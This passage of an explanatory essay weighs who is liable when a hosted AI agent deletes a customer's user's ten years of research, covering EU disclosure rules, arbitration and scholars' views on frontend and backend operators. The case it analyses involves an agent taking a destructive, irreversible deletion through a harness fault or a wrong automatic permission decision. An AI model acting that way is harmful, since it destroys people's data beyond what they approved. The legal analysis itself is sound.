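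| Wrong permission decision | The check was less safe than people are entitled to expect | The provider has the rules and error rates, and the log shows the decision |

The user has almost none of this evidence. Under the directive, she first has to present enough facts to make her claim plausible. A court can then order the firm or the provider to disclose relevant evidence, while protecting trade secrets. If the defendant doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the defendant proves otherwise. The court can also presume a defect if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the user has shown that a defect is likely. This would help most with the harness fault and the permission check.

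The firm can't use these rules to recover its own losses. Its dispute with Anthropic or OpenAI would go to arbitration, which for Anthropic's European customers takes place in Dublin under Irish law. Arbitration is usually private, so other customers may never learn that the same fault has come up before.

### Who should pay?

Legal scholars disagree about how to divide responsibility in cases like these. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, 2024) treats AI programs as agents that act for people and create risks for others. Ayres and Balkin argue that nobody should get a lower duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI one. On this view, the firm would be liable to the user for the deletion as if an employee had done it. The firm chose the task, earns money from the service, and is the easiest party for her to find. But if the harness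 was at fault, the firm pays for a mistake it couldn't have seen or prevented. And if the firm goes bankrupt, the user gets nothing unless she can also claim from the provider.

Guido Calabresi's *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) recommends placing the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. For the bad instruction, that is clearly the firm, which could have kept a backup or required approval. For the repeated call, it is probably the provider, because one correction to the harness protects every customer. This approach gives each side a reason to fix what it can. But a court has to know the cause before it can decide who could have prevented the accident most cheaply, and the provider holds much of the evidence about the cause.

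In *Robot Liability* (2019), Gerhard Wagner argues that manufacturers should bear more of the liability as machines become more autonomous, because control over the machines' behaviour passes from users to the manufacturers who design them. This argument fits hosted platforms unusually well, because the provider both makes the model and operates the harness. But the provider doesn't know that a database holds ten years of someone's research, or whether the customer has a backup. If it had to insure every customer against such losses, it would probably raise its prices for everyone or forbid agents to delete anything, and careful customers would be worse off because of careless ones.

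*Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies* (2019), a report by experts advising the European Commission, distinguishes a "frontend operator", who decides to use the technology and benefits from it, from a "backend operator", who continuously defines its features and supports it. The report proposes that whichever operator has more control over the risk should be strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of fault. The experts had in mind dangerous technologies in public places, such as vehicles and drones, so applying their proposal to hosted agents extends it.

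The family-history firm is a frontend operator and its provider is a backend operator, but it is hard to say which has more control. The firm chose the deletion tool and could have required approval, while the provider ran the harness and made the decision under `auto`. A court might have to hear the whole technical dispute before it knew whom the user should have sued. The test could also tempt providers to add settings mainly to shift liability, since a small firm with 40 safety settings has a lot of control on paper even if nobody there understands what most of them do.
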